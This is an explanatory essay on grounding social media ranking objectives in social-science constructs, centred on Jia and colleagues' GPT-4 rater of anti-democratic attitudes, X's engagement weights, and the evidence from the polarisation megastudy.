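# Grounding AI objectives in established social-science constructs

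## Why an AI objective might borrow a construct from social science

An objective function is the quantity that designers build an AI system to maximise or minimise. For systems that rank social media posts, that quantity has mostly come from engagement, meaning observable behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments and time spent, which people produce in huge amounts by using the service. Other things that people might want from social media, such as a healthy democracy, leave no such record, so an engineer who wanted a feed to support one would have no data to optimise for.

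In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), most of them at Stanford University, propose filling this gap with measures from social science. Psychologists and political scientists have spent decades defining things that nobody can observe directly, such as trust, well-being or hostility between parties, and writing questionnaires that measure them. Jia, Lam and colleagues propose rewriting such a measure as instructions for scoring text, having a language model such as GPT-4 apply the instructions to each post, and ranking the feed partly on the result. They call an objective made this way a societal objective function. Their example is a feed that lowers posts likely to promote anti-democratic attitudes among supporters of the two main US parties.

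### Measuring what nobody can see

A researcher studying loneliness, for example, starts with a definition, such as distress at having less company than one would like. Loneliness defined this way is a construct, an attribute that researchers cannot observe directly and so measure through indicators. The researcher then writes about ten questions (such as "How often do you feel left out?" and "How often is there someone you can talk to?"), scores each answer and adds up the scores. The set of questions is called a scale, and the whole procedure from definition to total score is called the operationalisation of the construct.

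Reliability means consistency across occasions, items or raters. The scale has good reliability if people whose lives haven't changed get nearly the same totals when they fill in the form again two weeks later. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the total as a measure of loneliness rather than something close to it, such as shyness or low mood. A form that asked only how many evenings a person spends at home would give very steady totals, but it would count people who are content to stay home as lonely.

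Sometimes the researcher has only text, such as a box of old diaries, and nobody to question. The researcher then uses a codebook instead of a questionnaire. A codebook is a set of written rules for scoring a passage, detailed enough that two raters working separately reach similar scores.

A phone company that wants to reduce loneliness but has no questionnaire data might design its software to increase the number of calls people make. The number of calls is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the company optimises in place of what it wants. In a feed, the proxy is engagement, which Jia and colleagues describe as a proxy for user satisfaction and, ultimately, for the platform's revenue. Engagement is attractive because data on it are abundant. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, but such answers are so much scarcer than clicks that engineers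 struggle to build an objective on them.

### How a feed turns predictions into an order

X, formerly Twitter, was the first very large platform to publish much of its ranking code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced what happens in the 2025 version when a user opens the "For You" timeline. The software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from others. Machine-learning models predict how the user will engage with each post. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe, and a last step adds advertisements.

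The ordering depends on how the software combines the predictions. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the rule as a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, such as a reply, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. In the 2023 release, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as an equally probable like. Such weights soon go out of date, and the set X published in August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5.0. Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts that can be checked against later behaviour, from the weights, which are "a judgment made by the platform".

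Some of the weights are already negative. In the code that X released in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported, the models also predict whether the user will block, mute or report the author, and these predictions pull a post down. A construct score can enter in the same way, as one more term:

S′ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ − λc

Here c is the post's score on the construct and λ is the weight on that score. The sign is minus because Jia and colleagues' construct is something to reduce; for mutual respect it would be plus. Unlike the p terms, c is the same for every reader.

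This example uses two invented posts. One attacks the opposing party's voters, and the other reports on a bill that both parties support. The weights are X's from 2023. The example uses the range of Jia and colleagues' democratic attitude model for c. This language-model rater scores each post from 1 to 3 on eight variables and adds the scores, so totals run from 8 to 24. A higher total means a more anti-democratic post. Subtracting 8 and dividing by 16 rescales the total to between 0 and 1.

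| | Attack on the other party | Report on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a reply (weight 13.5) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Probability of a repost (weight 1.0) | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a like (weight 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Engagement score S | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| Anti-democratic total | 20 | 9 |
| Rescaled total c | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Score S′ with λ = 1 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

Ranking by engagement alone puts the attack first, entirely because more people are likely to reply to it. Adding the construct term puts the report first, and any λ above about 0.70 would do the same. That threshold depends on the other weights. With a reply weight of 5.0 and everything else unchanged, it would be about 0.20.

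Adding the terms also has a weakness. Li and Gao point out that it makes each predicted action exchangeable for every other at a fixed rate, so plenty of expected likes can make up for a lack of expected replies. Predicted engagement can make up for a low rating on the construct in the same way. If the attack's probability of a reply rose from 0.08 to 0.10, the post would return to the top at λ = 1, even though it was just as anti-democratic as before. Jia and colleagues' downranking feed avoided the problem by sorting on the construct score alone, but a platform that also wants engagement has to accept some rate of exchange.

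### The proposal of 2023

In September 2023, *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, by Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, made the general argument for building feeds this way. They set out what they called a translational science between social research and machine learning. The thirteen authors came from computer science, communication, law, psychology and management science, and four of them had also worked on the anti-democratic attitudes study.

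One reason to borrow a construct from social science is that social media feeds already embed values, meaning beliefs about desirable end states. A ranking formula contains such beliefs even if nobody wrote them down. A platform that counts a reply as worth 27 likes, for example, has made a judgement about what a good post does. On this account, the values in current feeds are mostly individual ones, such as personal agency, enjoyment and stimulation. Platforms have long used more than raw engagement. Facebook built models from user surveys to reduce clickbait, and moderation teams remove content that breaks the rules. But platforms still test each change to a feed against measures such as daily active users and sessions per day, and those measures count most when goals conflict. When Facebook tried ranking posts lower if its users had judged them "bad for the world", it cancelled the change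 because people then used Facebook less.

Social scientists write detailed codebooks and scales so that different raters will agree and other teams can repeat the work. Bernstein and colleagues also argue that this detail is now precise enough for a language model to apply, which makes it possible to measure many values that word lists and sentiment scores never captured. They give a four-step recipe, from choosing the construct to putting the tested model into the feed, and imagine a shared repository of vetted constructs that any platform could use. In 2023, they supported this with one construct that they had taken through all four steps. This shows that the recipe can work once, but a repository would need much more evidence.

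The case for the method depends on seven premises:

1. Engagement leaves out values that matter to society.
2. A vetted construct can stand for such a value.
3. Its scale can become a machine score that still measures the construct.
4. Optimising the score improves the value among the people affected.
5. The recipe works for other values.
6. The score survives being made a target, despite Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its link with what it measured once people optimise it.
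7. Someone may legitimately set the objective and its weight.

If premise 1 is false, nobody needs the method. If premise 3 is false, a platform would be optimising some other quantity under the construct's name, which may be worse than openly optimising clicks. Even if premise 5 is false, the method could still be a good tool for reducing partisan hostility.

### What engagement leaves out

Part of the argument for premise 1 needs no experiment. A weighted sum can respond only to what its terms measure, and a term that counts replies treats a furious reply and a friendly one the same. Jia and colleagues define partisan animosity as negative thoughts, feelings and behaviour towards a political out-group. This animosity may not show in engagement at all, and they note that hostile posts can even draw more activity. Negative signals such as mutes are of limited help, because a reader who dislikes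 a post may mute its author, but a partisan who enjoys an attack on the other side has no reason to, and that partisan's attitude is the one at issue.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed in a preregistered audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to an out-group and that users said made them feel worse about that group. This evidence is the closest match to premise 1, since the harm is between groups and the comparison isolates the effect of the algorithmic feed.

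In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined whether X's feed matches what its users say they care about. According to Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), the team surveyed 715 X users on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic human values, which include humility and hedonism. They then scored the posts in each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds for the same values. Posts that clashed with a user's stated values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that fitted them. The researchers' explanation is that people engage more with what they disagree with, and the platform treats that engagement as a sign that they want more.

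That is good evidence that engagement is a poor proxy for what individuals value. It does not show that engagement neglects what a society needs, because a feed could match every user's stated values and still set users against one another. Epstein himself told Stanford that ranking by stated values might do little more than reflect personal tastes.

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) measured the mismatch in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. They let people set weights on Schwartz's values and re-ranked those users' own feeds accordingly. Across 188 feeds, the new order had an average rank correlation of 0.06 with the engagement order, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Engagement ranking therefore seems nearly unrelated to the values these users chose, rather than opposed to them. Bernstein co-authored both this study and Epstein and colleagues',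 so neither is independent of the proposal they support.

Li and Gao's work gives reasons both for and against borrowing a construct. They rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm as a simulation, fitted it to posts from the 2024 US election, and measured how much exposure went to posts linking to low-credibility sites. Changing the engagement weights did little to narrow the gap between low- and high-credibility posts and sometimes widened it, which suggests that tuning alone will not recover a value the formula lacks. But the gap did narrow under a different rule that used only engagement predictions. The simulated feed held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes, the kinds of engagement that take some thought. If simulations of this sort hold up on a live platform, then for some values a better use of engagement data may achieve part of what a borrowed construct is meant to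 achieve.

Showing that the omission changes people is harder. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) reported an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users in which turning on the algorithmic feed shifted political opinions in a conservative direction, and the shift lasted after users returned to the chronological feed. Over the seven weeks, however, the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation or partisanship. This result doesn't contradict Premise 1, which is about what the formula leaves out, but it is a reason to be more cautious about expecting large reductions in hostility from putting the missing term back.

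One defence of engagement is that it also serves what users want. Feeds ranked by engagement keep more users than chronological feeds do, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge, and people would presumably leave a service they found worthless. Bernstein and colleagues add an argument that critics of engagement tend to skip. Marginalised groups often lack equal access to the main public debate, and a system that connects like-minded people by their activity can help them find one another and develop a collective voice. The same system makes it easier for harassers to find an audience, and Bernstein and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

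This reply seems right, and it is a reason to keep the engagement terms in the formula, but it does not show that those terms are complete. Whether people return to a service is itself a behavioural measure that doesn't capture why they return, and a service can benefit each user while harming people who never opened the app. Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), a plain-language version of the commentary, goes further and claims that feeds could do better on several values at once, because nobody has yet tried to model the missing ones directly. Facebook's cancelled experiment is a reason not to assume this. The societal term reduced usage there, and a platform in that position has to choose the size of λ according to how much usage it will give up.

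## Choosing a construct to stand for a value

Premise 2 is that a vetted construct can stand for a value that engagement leaves out. In Jia and colleagues' example, the value is democracy, the construct is anti-democratic attitudes, and the instrument is a set of survey questions for supporters of the two main US parties. The meaning narrows from value to construct, and again from construct to instrument.

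### From democracy to a survey question

Most accounts of democracy include elections whose losers step aside, courts that can overrule a government, a free press, and citizens who have a fair chance of being heard. Much of that depends on institutions and on what people in power do, but the construct of anti-democratic attitudes covers only what citizens think and feel. A country's citizens could therefore score well while its government was closing newspapers. The construct also assumes two rival camps. Jia and colleagues screened out "true independents", who lean towards neither party and for whom questions about "the other party" would have made little sense.

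Jia and colleagues measured partisan animosity in their participants with a feeling thermometer, which asks people to rate how warm or cold they feel towards a group. This is even narrower than the definition of partisan animosity, which covers behaviour as well as feelings. Someone who feels fairly warm towards Republicans but would never hire one shows animosity by the definition but little on the thermometer. A claim about supporting democracy therefore rests largely on how much participants' warmth ratings changed.

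Nobody can score a post for democracy as a whole, and Bernstein and colleagues accept that there is always a gap between a value and what a system measures in its place. Whether the gap matters depends on the content of the questions, which come from Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu's *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024), a survey experiment with more than 80 authors and 32,059 participants.

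| Variable | Meaning | Sample question, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters | How cold or warm do you feel towards them? |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Support for one's own side breaking rules of fair elections, checks and balances or civil liberties | Should your party refuse to accept an election it loses? |
| Support for partisan violence | Support for one's own side using violence against the other | Is violence justified if the other party wins more races? |
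| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to vote for one's own party's candidates when they have broken those rules | How would you vote if your party's candidate said it should reject a defeat? |
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | Resistance to the parties working together | How much would you like elected Democrats and Republicans to cooperate? |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | Can you trust most people, or must you be very careful? |
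| Social distance | Reluctance to have personal contact with the other side | How comfortable are you with close friends from the other party? |
| Biased evaluation of politicised facts | Doubt about facts that suit the other party | Did the other party's president win office lawfully? |

Jia and colleagues' table pairs the questions on cooperation, distrust and distance with the wrong variables, so the megastudy's version is the better source for anyone reusing the construct.

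Jia and colleagues call all eight variables "antidemocratic attitudes". Voelkel and colleagues reserve that term for support for actions that undermine fair elections, checks and balances or civil liberties, or that involve political violence. Only three of the eight fit that definition: the items on practices, violence and candidates. Among the others, social distrust isn't about parties, and a person can oppose a particular cross-party deal without wanting to harm democracy. The broader usage may partly reflect the version of the megastudy available in 2023. That preprint, Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues' *Megastudy identifying effective interventions to strengthen Americans' democratic attitudes*, had one umbrella term in its title. The published title lists partisan animosity separately, and the results give a good reason to do so.

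### What 25 treatments could and could not move

A megastudy is one large experiment that tests many treatments on the same population with the same outcome measures, so researchers can compare them directly. Voelkel and colleagues issued an open call for short online treatments that might reduce partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices or support for partisan violence. They received 252 ideas from 419 people in 17 countries, and 29 academics and practitioners helped them pick 25. One treatment was a video of British people bonding across political disagreements. Another showed participants survey figures indicating that few of their political opponents support undemocratic actions.

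The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the 25 treatments or to a control group that saw no treatment, then asked the questions. They had preregistered the three outcomes named in the call and also measured the other five. They put every outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages below come from the control group.

| Outcome | Average without treatment | Treatments that reduced it, of 25 | Correlation with effects on animosity |
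|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 68.1 | 23 | – |
| Undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Partisan violence | 10.8 | 5 | −0.02 |
| Undemocratic candidates | 52.5 | 6 | 0.56 |
| Opposition to cooperation | 20.9 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Social distrust | 53.5 | 11 | 0.73 |
| Social distance | 30.7 | 12 | 0.71 |
| Biased view of facts | 51.6 | 5 | 0.45 |

Animosity was easy to reduce. The treatments lowered it by 5.0 points on average, which Voelkel and colleagues equate with about eight years of its rise in recent decades, and the British video lowered it by 10.5. The largest reductions in support were 5.8 points for undemocratic practices and 2.8 for violence, but these two outcomes had less room to fall. As a share of the starting level, the most effective treatment for each cut support for violence by about a quarter and animosity by about 15%. It seems that anti-democratic attitudes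 can be changed, though few of the treatments did so.

The last column of the table matters most for a combined score. It shows the correlation between the treatments' effects on animosity and their effects on another outcome, such as social distance. The correlation is close to 1 if treatments that lower animosity also tend to lower the other outcome, and close to 0 if the effect on one doesn't help predict the effect on the other. Treatments that reduced animosity also tended to reduce distrust and social distance. Their effects on animosity were only weakly correlated with their effects on support for undemocratic practices, and not correlated with their effects on support for violence. Voelkel and colleagues conclude that animosity isn't a single construct underlying the rest.

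Before the results were known, the researchers asked 98 academics who work on polarisation to forecast the effects. The forecasts implied a higher correlation, 0.46, between animosity and each of those two outcomes. But twenty-five treatments is a small number for this kind of analysis. By a standard calculation, the 95% interval around the 0.25 correlation for undemocratic practices runs from about −0.16 to 0.59, so the academics may still be right about that outcome. For violence, the interval runs from about −0.41 to 0.38, which excludes their forecast, although small and noisy effects would also pull a correlation towards zero.

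Some treatments improved one outcome but worsened another. One told participants that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of polarising media. It was the second most effective treatment at reducing animosity, but it increased support for undemocratic practices. Another showed unrest and police repression in countries where democracy had collapsed, followed by scenes from the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. It was the second most effective at reducing support for undemocratic practices, but it increased support for violence, mainly among the most conservative Republicans.

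These results are directly relevant to the democratic attitude model, which adds eight ratings into one total. Answers on a loneliness scale can be added up because they all reflect the same underlying attribute. The eight variables behave more like the prices in a price index, which can move separately, and the total depends on how much weight each one gets. Voelkel and colleagues report each outcome separately and never rely on an eight-part total. Jia and colleagues chose to weight the ratings equally, and the megastudy does not test that choice.

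### Whether less animosity protects democracy

If a feed mainly reduces animosity, the case that it serves democracy depends on whether animosity weakens democratic norms. It could plausibly do so in two ways. People who see the other side as a menace may become less willing to accept losing to it. People who believe in equal rights in the abstract may also make exceptions for opponents they detest, and warmer feelings would make those exceptions harder to justify.

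Surveys find an uneven link between animosity and weaker support for democratic norms. The 2020 working paper *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Support for Democratic Norms?*, by Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues, found that affective polarisation (dislike and distrust of people from the other party) does not necessarily weaken that support. The relationship depended on which party a person belonged to, much as it does for ordinary policy issues. One reading is that people who strongly dislike the other side follow their own party's line on democratic rules as they would on tax. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* (2024), a study of anti-democratic attitudes among the US public, cites work suggesting that affectively polarised people respond especially strongly to cues from party leaders. If that is right, the effect of animosity on norms depends heavily on what leaders are urging at the time,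 and a feed could do more for those norms by spreading statements from leaders who accept election results. Both treatments of this kind in the megastudy reduced support for violence.

Experiments give a more direct test, because researchers can lower animosity and then see whether support for democratic norms rises. *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* (Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, 2023) reports five such experiments with 12,341 people. In one method, described in *Putting the affect into affective polarisation*, participants played a money-sharing game and believed that a particularly generous partner belonged to the other party. The experiments lowered affective polarisation by the equivalent of three decades of change. Answers to general questions about personal relations across party lines improved, but the researchers found no evidence of an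 effect on many political outcomes, such as how participants reacted to information about their own representatives in Congress.

Chu, Stagnaro and colleagues (2023) tested three interventions on 8,385 people and reached the conclusion in their title, *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not improve anti-democratic attitudes*. Several of them also worked on the megastudy, so the two results are not fully independent. Broockman and colleagues are a separate team, which makes the agreement more convincing.

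The megastudy complicates this picture because treatments that reduced animosity also tended to reduce support for undemocratic candidates, with a correlation of 0.56, and how people vote arguably matters more than what they endorse in a survey. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that people who refuse to vote for a rule-breaking candidate from their own party may let the other party win the seat, which bothers them less if they dislike that party less. But only the four treatments that reduced animosity most also significantly reduced support for such candidates. The two treatments that reduced that support most worked by correcting false beliefs about opponents and by warning of democratic collapse, so lowering animosity was probably not the best way to reduce it.

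Almost all of this evidence comes from the United States. A study published in 2026 and reported in the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* ran the same survey experiment in nine democracies, with about 2,000 people in each. The treatment group read that supporters of their favourite and least favourite parties have a lot in common, and then wrote down at least three similarities. Across the nine countries, this warmed feelings towards the disliked group by almost four points out of 100. It also raised support for universal suffrage and for the disliked party's right to stand in elections. In the United States, however, the researchers found no such benefits, and in Italy several outcomes got worse.

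Berntzen, who co-wrote the study, told the University of Bergen that the American result doesn't mean polarisation there is harmless, since feelings may now be so entrenched that an experiment cannot shift them. That is a fair caution about his own US sample, where warmth rose by only about three points, a change that was not statistically significant. But it does little to explain the other American studies, which shifted feelings a good deal and still found little change in norms. The nine-country study is better evidence that the link varies between countries, which is awkward for a construct meant for a global platform's ranking formula.

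Another possibility is that animosity is a symptom of other factors. Vanagt's 2025 conference paper, *From Partisan Hearts to Cynical Minds*, proposes that these factors drive both animosity and attitudes to democracy, sometimes in opposite directions. Someone who follows politics closely may dislike the other party more and also care more about fair rules, while someone who despises all politicians may dislike the other party and care less about fair rules. Surveys that include both kinds of people would show the uneven correlations researchers have found. *The evolving study of political polarization*, a 2026 review, also considers the symptom account a likely interpretation of the experiments.

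All these experiments warm people toward the other party for a few minutes and then ask questions. They can't rule out that thirty years of mutual dislike might wear down norms in ways that no brief reversal could repair, for instance by changing which candidates stand for office. Still, they make it hard to promise that a feed which lowers animosity by a few points will make American democracy safer. They support the more modest claim that such a feed may leave people more willing to trust and befriend one another across party lines. Many people would want that for its own sake, and a platform could defend the objective on those grounds without mentioning democracy.

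### Doubts about the questions

American political scientists have used the feeling thermometer since the 1970s, so it allows comparisons over decades. Its main weakness is that, when asked about "Democrats" or "Republicans", one person may picture a neighbour and another a senator. This matters for feeds because political posts are often about politicians. A feed with fewer attacks on senators might raise the ratings given by people who picture senators, without changing how they treat their neighbours.

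Voelkel and colleagues partly answered this question by giving each participant 50 cents to divide with a stranger who supported the other party. People in the control group gave away 17.6 cents on average, and the treatments raised that by 2.2 cents. Treatments that raised thermometer ratings more also increased giving more, with a correlation of 0.83. Since the stranger was an ordinary supporter and the money was real, at least part of the change in ratings seems to reflect feelings about fellow citizens, though the stakes were very small.

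Researchers also disagree about which ratings to use. Many measure affective polarisation as the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other. Jia and colleagues use only the rating of the other party. Suppose a woman rates her own party 80 and the other 20, and a month later rates them 60 and 20. Her polarisation has dropped from 60 to 40 by the first measure, but her animosity towards the other party hasn't changed.

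These choices can also affect the argument about democracy. *Appraising Measurements of Affective Polarisation in Multiparty Systems* compared several measures among 2,174 people in Belgium and the Netherlands, including likes and dislikes, avoidance, and feelings about parties as opposed to voters. The measures had common factors but partly different causes, and their links to the supposed consequences of polarisation varied strongly. Two teams could therefore use respectable measures of nominally the same construct and disagree about whether it does harm.

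The violence question has a different problem, which is that careless answers could inflate the measured level of support. In 2022 Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues published *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, which Voelkel and colleagues cite when they describe average support as low. If one respondent in ten clicked at random on the scale from 0 to 100, this would add about five points to the average even if nobody supported violence, and the control group's average was only 10.8. Random clicking should be about equally common in every treatment group, so comparisons between treatments are more reliable than the average itself. But a platform that justified its objective by pointing to widespread support for violence would be relying on weak evidence.

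### Reasons for choosing this construct

Jia and colleagues chose the construct because a very large study, with many contributing researchers, had recently vetted it, and because it is broad enough to reflect the competing concerns in a real feed. They do not claim that it is the only construct that matters or that its current form is perfect. They argue more generally that borrowing expertise is more productive than inventing a measure from scratch, and the thermometer's long record supports this.

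Their specific reasons are weaker than they first appear. The megastudy vetted eight measures separately and found that some were largely unrelated, which counts against treating breadth as an advantage. The hundreds of outside contributors submitted treatments, but the organisers chose the five extra outcomes. The large number of contributors is therefore good evidence that researchers are interested in the three outcomes named in the call, but not that they endorse all eight.

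A team choosing a construct for another value would want a definition that most specialists accept. Partisan animosity meets this standard only moderately well, since some researchers count avoiding opponents as part of it and others treat avoidance as a consequence. This disagreement matters when a platform finds that animosity has fallen and has to say what has improved. The team would also want an instrument that other people have already used and criticised, preferably one that has been checked against behaviour, as in the money-sharing task.

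It should also know what causes the attribute to change, because a feed can affect the attribute only through what its posts show. In the megastudy, the treatments that reduced animosity most introduced likeable people from the other side or stressed an identity shared by both parties, so adding posts of that kind might achieve more than pushing hostile ones down. *Beyond Observational Relationships* (2025) reports an experiment in ten Western countries which found that disputes over policy also cause partisan animosity. A feed could therefore lower animosity by showing less political argument of any kind, though few people would call that a gain for democracy.

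The construct must also leave signs in text. Name-calling is easy to see in a post, but general distrust of other people usually isn't. The original questions measure people, whereas a feed has to rate posts, so Jia and colleagues asked how far a post would promote each attitude in its audience. That can be hard to judge, as the megastudy shows. Its video of riots and repression was full of alarming images, and a rater looking for emotion and exaggeration might well mark it as harmful, yet it reduced support for undemocratic practices more than almost anything else tested. It also increased support for violence, so a rater who marked it down for that reason would have been right.

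Finally, the people affected should be able to accept the construct as fair. The mix of eight variables helps with this. In the control group, Republicans scored higher on undemocratic practices, undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation and distrust, while Democrats scored higher on violence and social distance. Voelkel and colleagues call the differences modest, with large overlaps between the parties. An objective built only on election denial would seem to many Republicans to target them, and one built only on violence and social distance might seem to Democrats to target them. However, similar averages among survey respondents don't guarantee that the score would push down equal numbers of posts from each side, and who may choose the construct is a separate question.

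### The same value under a different construct

Someone else might start from democracy and choose the quality of deliberation as the construct. Bernstein and colleagues mention the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that democracy flourishes where it has public spheres for debate. On that view, a good contribution gives reasons, answers opposing arguments and treats opponents with respect. Political scientists have codebooks for this too, written mainly for parliamentary debates, so the same method could work here.

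In one invented post, an angry Democrat writes that the "crooks" in the Republican majority on the county board have closed three polling stations, all in Democratic areas. She then answers the board's claim that the closures save $40,000, cites its own report on waiting times, and suggests another way to find the money. In a second invented post, a man writes that it was lovely to see neighbours from both parties at the county fair.

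Jia and colleagues' codebook treats name-calling and emotion as signs of partisan animosity, so the first post would get the highest rating on that variable, and the feed would place it below the second. A rater of deliberation would mark the first post down for "crooks" but still prefer it, because the second contains no argument. The first post is also about access to voting, which is closer to the core of democracy than anything at the fair. *The evolving study of political polarization* describes critics who worry about cases like this one. They argue that treating strong disagreement as a psychological fault can hide real disputes about power and justice, and that anger sometimes helps marginalised groups challenge those in power.

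A third post shows why deliberation is not simply the better choice. Its author argues that the state legislature should ignore the certified vote and appoint its own presidential electors. The author is polite, gives reasons with footnotes and answers objections, so the post might score very well on deliberation. The anti-democratic construct has a variable for this, support for undemocratic practices. But if the post got a 3 on that variable and a 1 on the other seven, its total would be 10. If the angry post about polling stations got a 3 for animosity, a 2 on two other variables and a 1 on the remaining five, its total would be 12, and the feed would rank the angry post below the call to overturn an election.

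## Turning a survey scale into a ranking score

Jia and colleagues took the eight variables from questionnaire to working feed in seven steps:

1. Choose a construct that researchers have already defined and measured.
2. Adapt its definitions into a codebook for rating posts.
3. Have people rate a set of posts with the codebook.
4. Rank a feed by the human ratings and test it on users.
5. Rewrite the codebook as prompts for a language model.
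6. Compare the model's ratings with the human ones, using posts that played no part in refining the prompts.
7. Rank a feed by the model's ratings and test that on users too.

The four-step recipe from Bernstein and colleagues is shorter because it goes straight from construct to model and uses human ratings only to check the model's accuracy. It has no experiments on users, which are important because adapting the scale changes what it measures.

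### From people's attitudes to posts

Because a post has no attitudes of its own, Jia and colleagues had to choose which attitudes their codebook for posts would cover. They chose the attitudes that readers will hold after reading a post, rather than the author's attitudes or those the words express.

The choice suits the purpose, since a platform that wants less hostility needs to know how posts affect their readers. But survey respondents report their own attitudes, whereas this method assumes that raters can tell from a post's text how it will change the attitudes of thousands of people they have never met. Nothing in the record of the original scale supports this assumption, because decades of thermometer ratings show how warmly Americans feel towards the other party but not which posts would change those feelings.

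A single rating also has to represent readers who react differently. An insult aimed at Republicans might make one Democrat colder towards Republicans, while another might find it so unfair that she feels some sympathy for them. A Republican who reads it might become colder towards Democrats.

The codebook makes the forecast manageable by tying it to features that a rater can see. Two members of the research team took most of these features from the existing definitions, but they added some, such as "emotion or exaggeration", while working on the coding scheme. The forecast then depends on the more specific assumption that name-calling and emotional language push readers towards anti-democratic attitudes. Testing that assumption requires showing people the posts, as the experiments in steps 4 and 7 do. But those experiments test the order of a whole feed, so they can't confirm the rating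 of any one post.

### Why people rate the posts first

The team used CrowdTangle, a tool from Facebook's owner, Meta, for tracking public posts. They gathered the 10,000 posts from January 2023 with the most interactions on the pages of politicians, parties, government bodies and similar accounts. They then divided these posts into bands by engagement and sampled from every band, for a total of 405 posts with between 24 and 92,520 interactions each.

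On each variable, the two researchers gave a post a 1 for no sign of the attitude, a 2 for some sign and a 3 for a strong sign. The 405 posts needed 3,240 ratings, and the researchers agreed closely.

Nobody could rate a real platform's posts by hand, and Jia and colleagues always meant to automate the work. They started with a hand-ranked feed as a stand-in for a hypothetical "perfect" AI, one that applies the codebook exactly as the experts do. If that feed had left people's attitudes unchanged, a model that imitated the experts would have had little chance of doing better, and the team could have stopped before writing any prompts.

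This order also helps locate faults. If the hand-ranked feed changes attitudes and the machine-ranked feed doesn't, the problem is probably in the machine's ratings. If neither feed changes attitudes, the codebook or the construct is more likely to be the cause. Jia and colleagues recommend the same order to companies, partly because a small trial with hand-rated posts puts far fewer users at risk than a large launch.

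"Perfect" here means only faithful to the codebook. Two researchers can apply a codebook consistently and still be wrong about how posts affect readers, and a model trained on readers' actual reactions might outperform them. The hand-ranked feed therefore shows roughly the best a model can do by imitating these raters, which may be well short of the best possible rating.

### What the prompts contain

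The hand-ranked feed reduced partisan animosity, so the team then wrote eight prompts, one for each variable, for GPT-4, the leading model at the time. The prompts were zero-shot, meaning they included no worked examples. Each prompt contains the variable's name and definition, a list of factors to look for, and rules for converting the factors into a rating. The post follows in a separate message.

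The model returns a rating and then a reason for it. A language model generates its words in order, so the reason can't affect the rating, though it can help a person notice a misreading. The team set the model's temperature, which controls how much its output varies, to 0.7, so the same post can get different ratings on different runs.

Jia and colleagues refined the wording of the prompts on 205 of the posts and kept the other 200 for the final test. Good agreement on the first set might have shown only that the wording fitted those posts. On the 200 new posts, the model's totals produced an order fairly close to the human one.

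The factors are labeled A, B, B1 and B2. In the variable for support for partisan violence, for example, A is support for the violence itself, B1 is partisan name-calling and B2 is emotion or exaggeration. On every variable, a post with none of the factors gets a 1 and a post with all of them gets a 3, but the rules for a 2 differ between variables.

The last column of the table applies the rules to the angry Democrat's post about the three closed polling stations, in which she calls the Republicans on the county board "crooks".

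| Variable | Factor A | Other factors | What earns a 2 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Partisan name-calling | B: emotion or exaggeration | A or B | 3 |
| Undemocratic practices | Support for such practices | B1: partisan name-calling; B2: emotion or exaggeration | B1 or B2 without A | 2 |
| Partisan violence | Support for such violence | B1: partisan name-calling; B2: emotion or exaggeration | B1 or B2 without A | 2 |
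| Undemocratic candidates | Support for such candidates | B1: partisan name-calling; B2: emotion or exaggeration | A without B1 or B2 | 1 |
| Opposition to cooperation | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust | B: emotion or exaggeration | A or B | 3 |
| Social distrust | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust | B: emotion or exaggeration | A or B | 3 |
| Social distance | Terms that increase distrust, distance, hate or prejudice | B1: emotion or exaggeration; B2: events that damage communities, such as a mass shooting | A without B1 or B2 | 2 |
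| Biased view of facts | Partial facts, or a political stance on a controversial issue | B: emotion or exaggeration | A or B | 3 |

The prompt for undemocratic practices lists cutting polling stations in opponents' areas as an example. She objects to such a cut, so factor A is absent, but her name-calling and anger still earn a 2. Two of the ratings need some judgement because the rules don't cover the post's combination of factors. For undemocratic candidates, a 1 seems right because she backs none. For social distance, a 2 is the cautious choice because the post has hostile terms and emotion but no event comparable to a mass shooting.

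The total is 19, well above the 12 assumed for this post in the comparison with the call to overturn an election, because "crooks" and the angry tone count towards seven of the eight variables.

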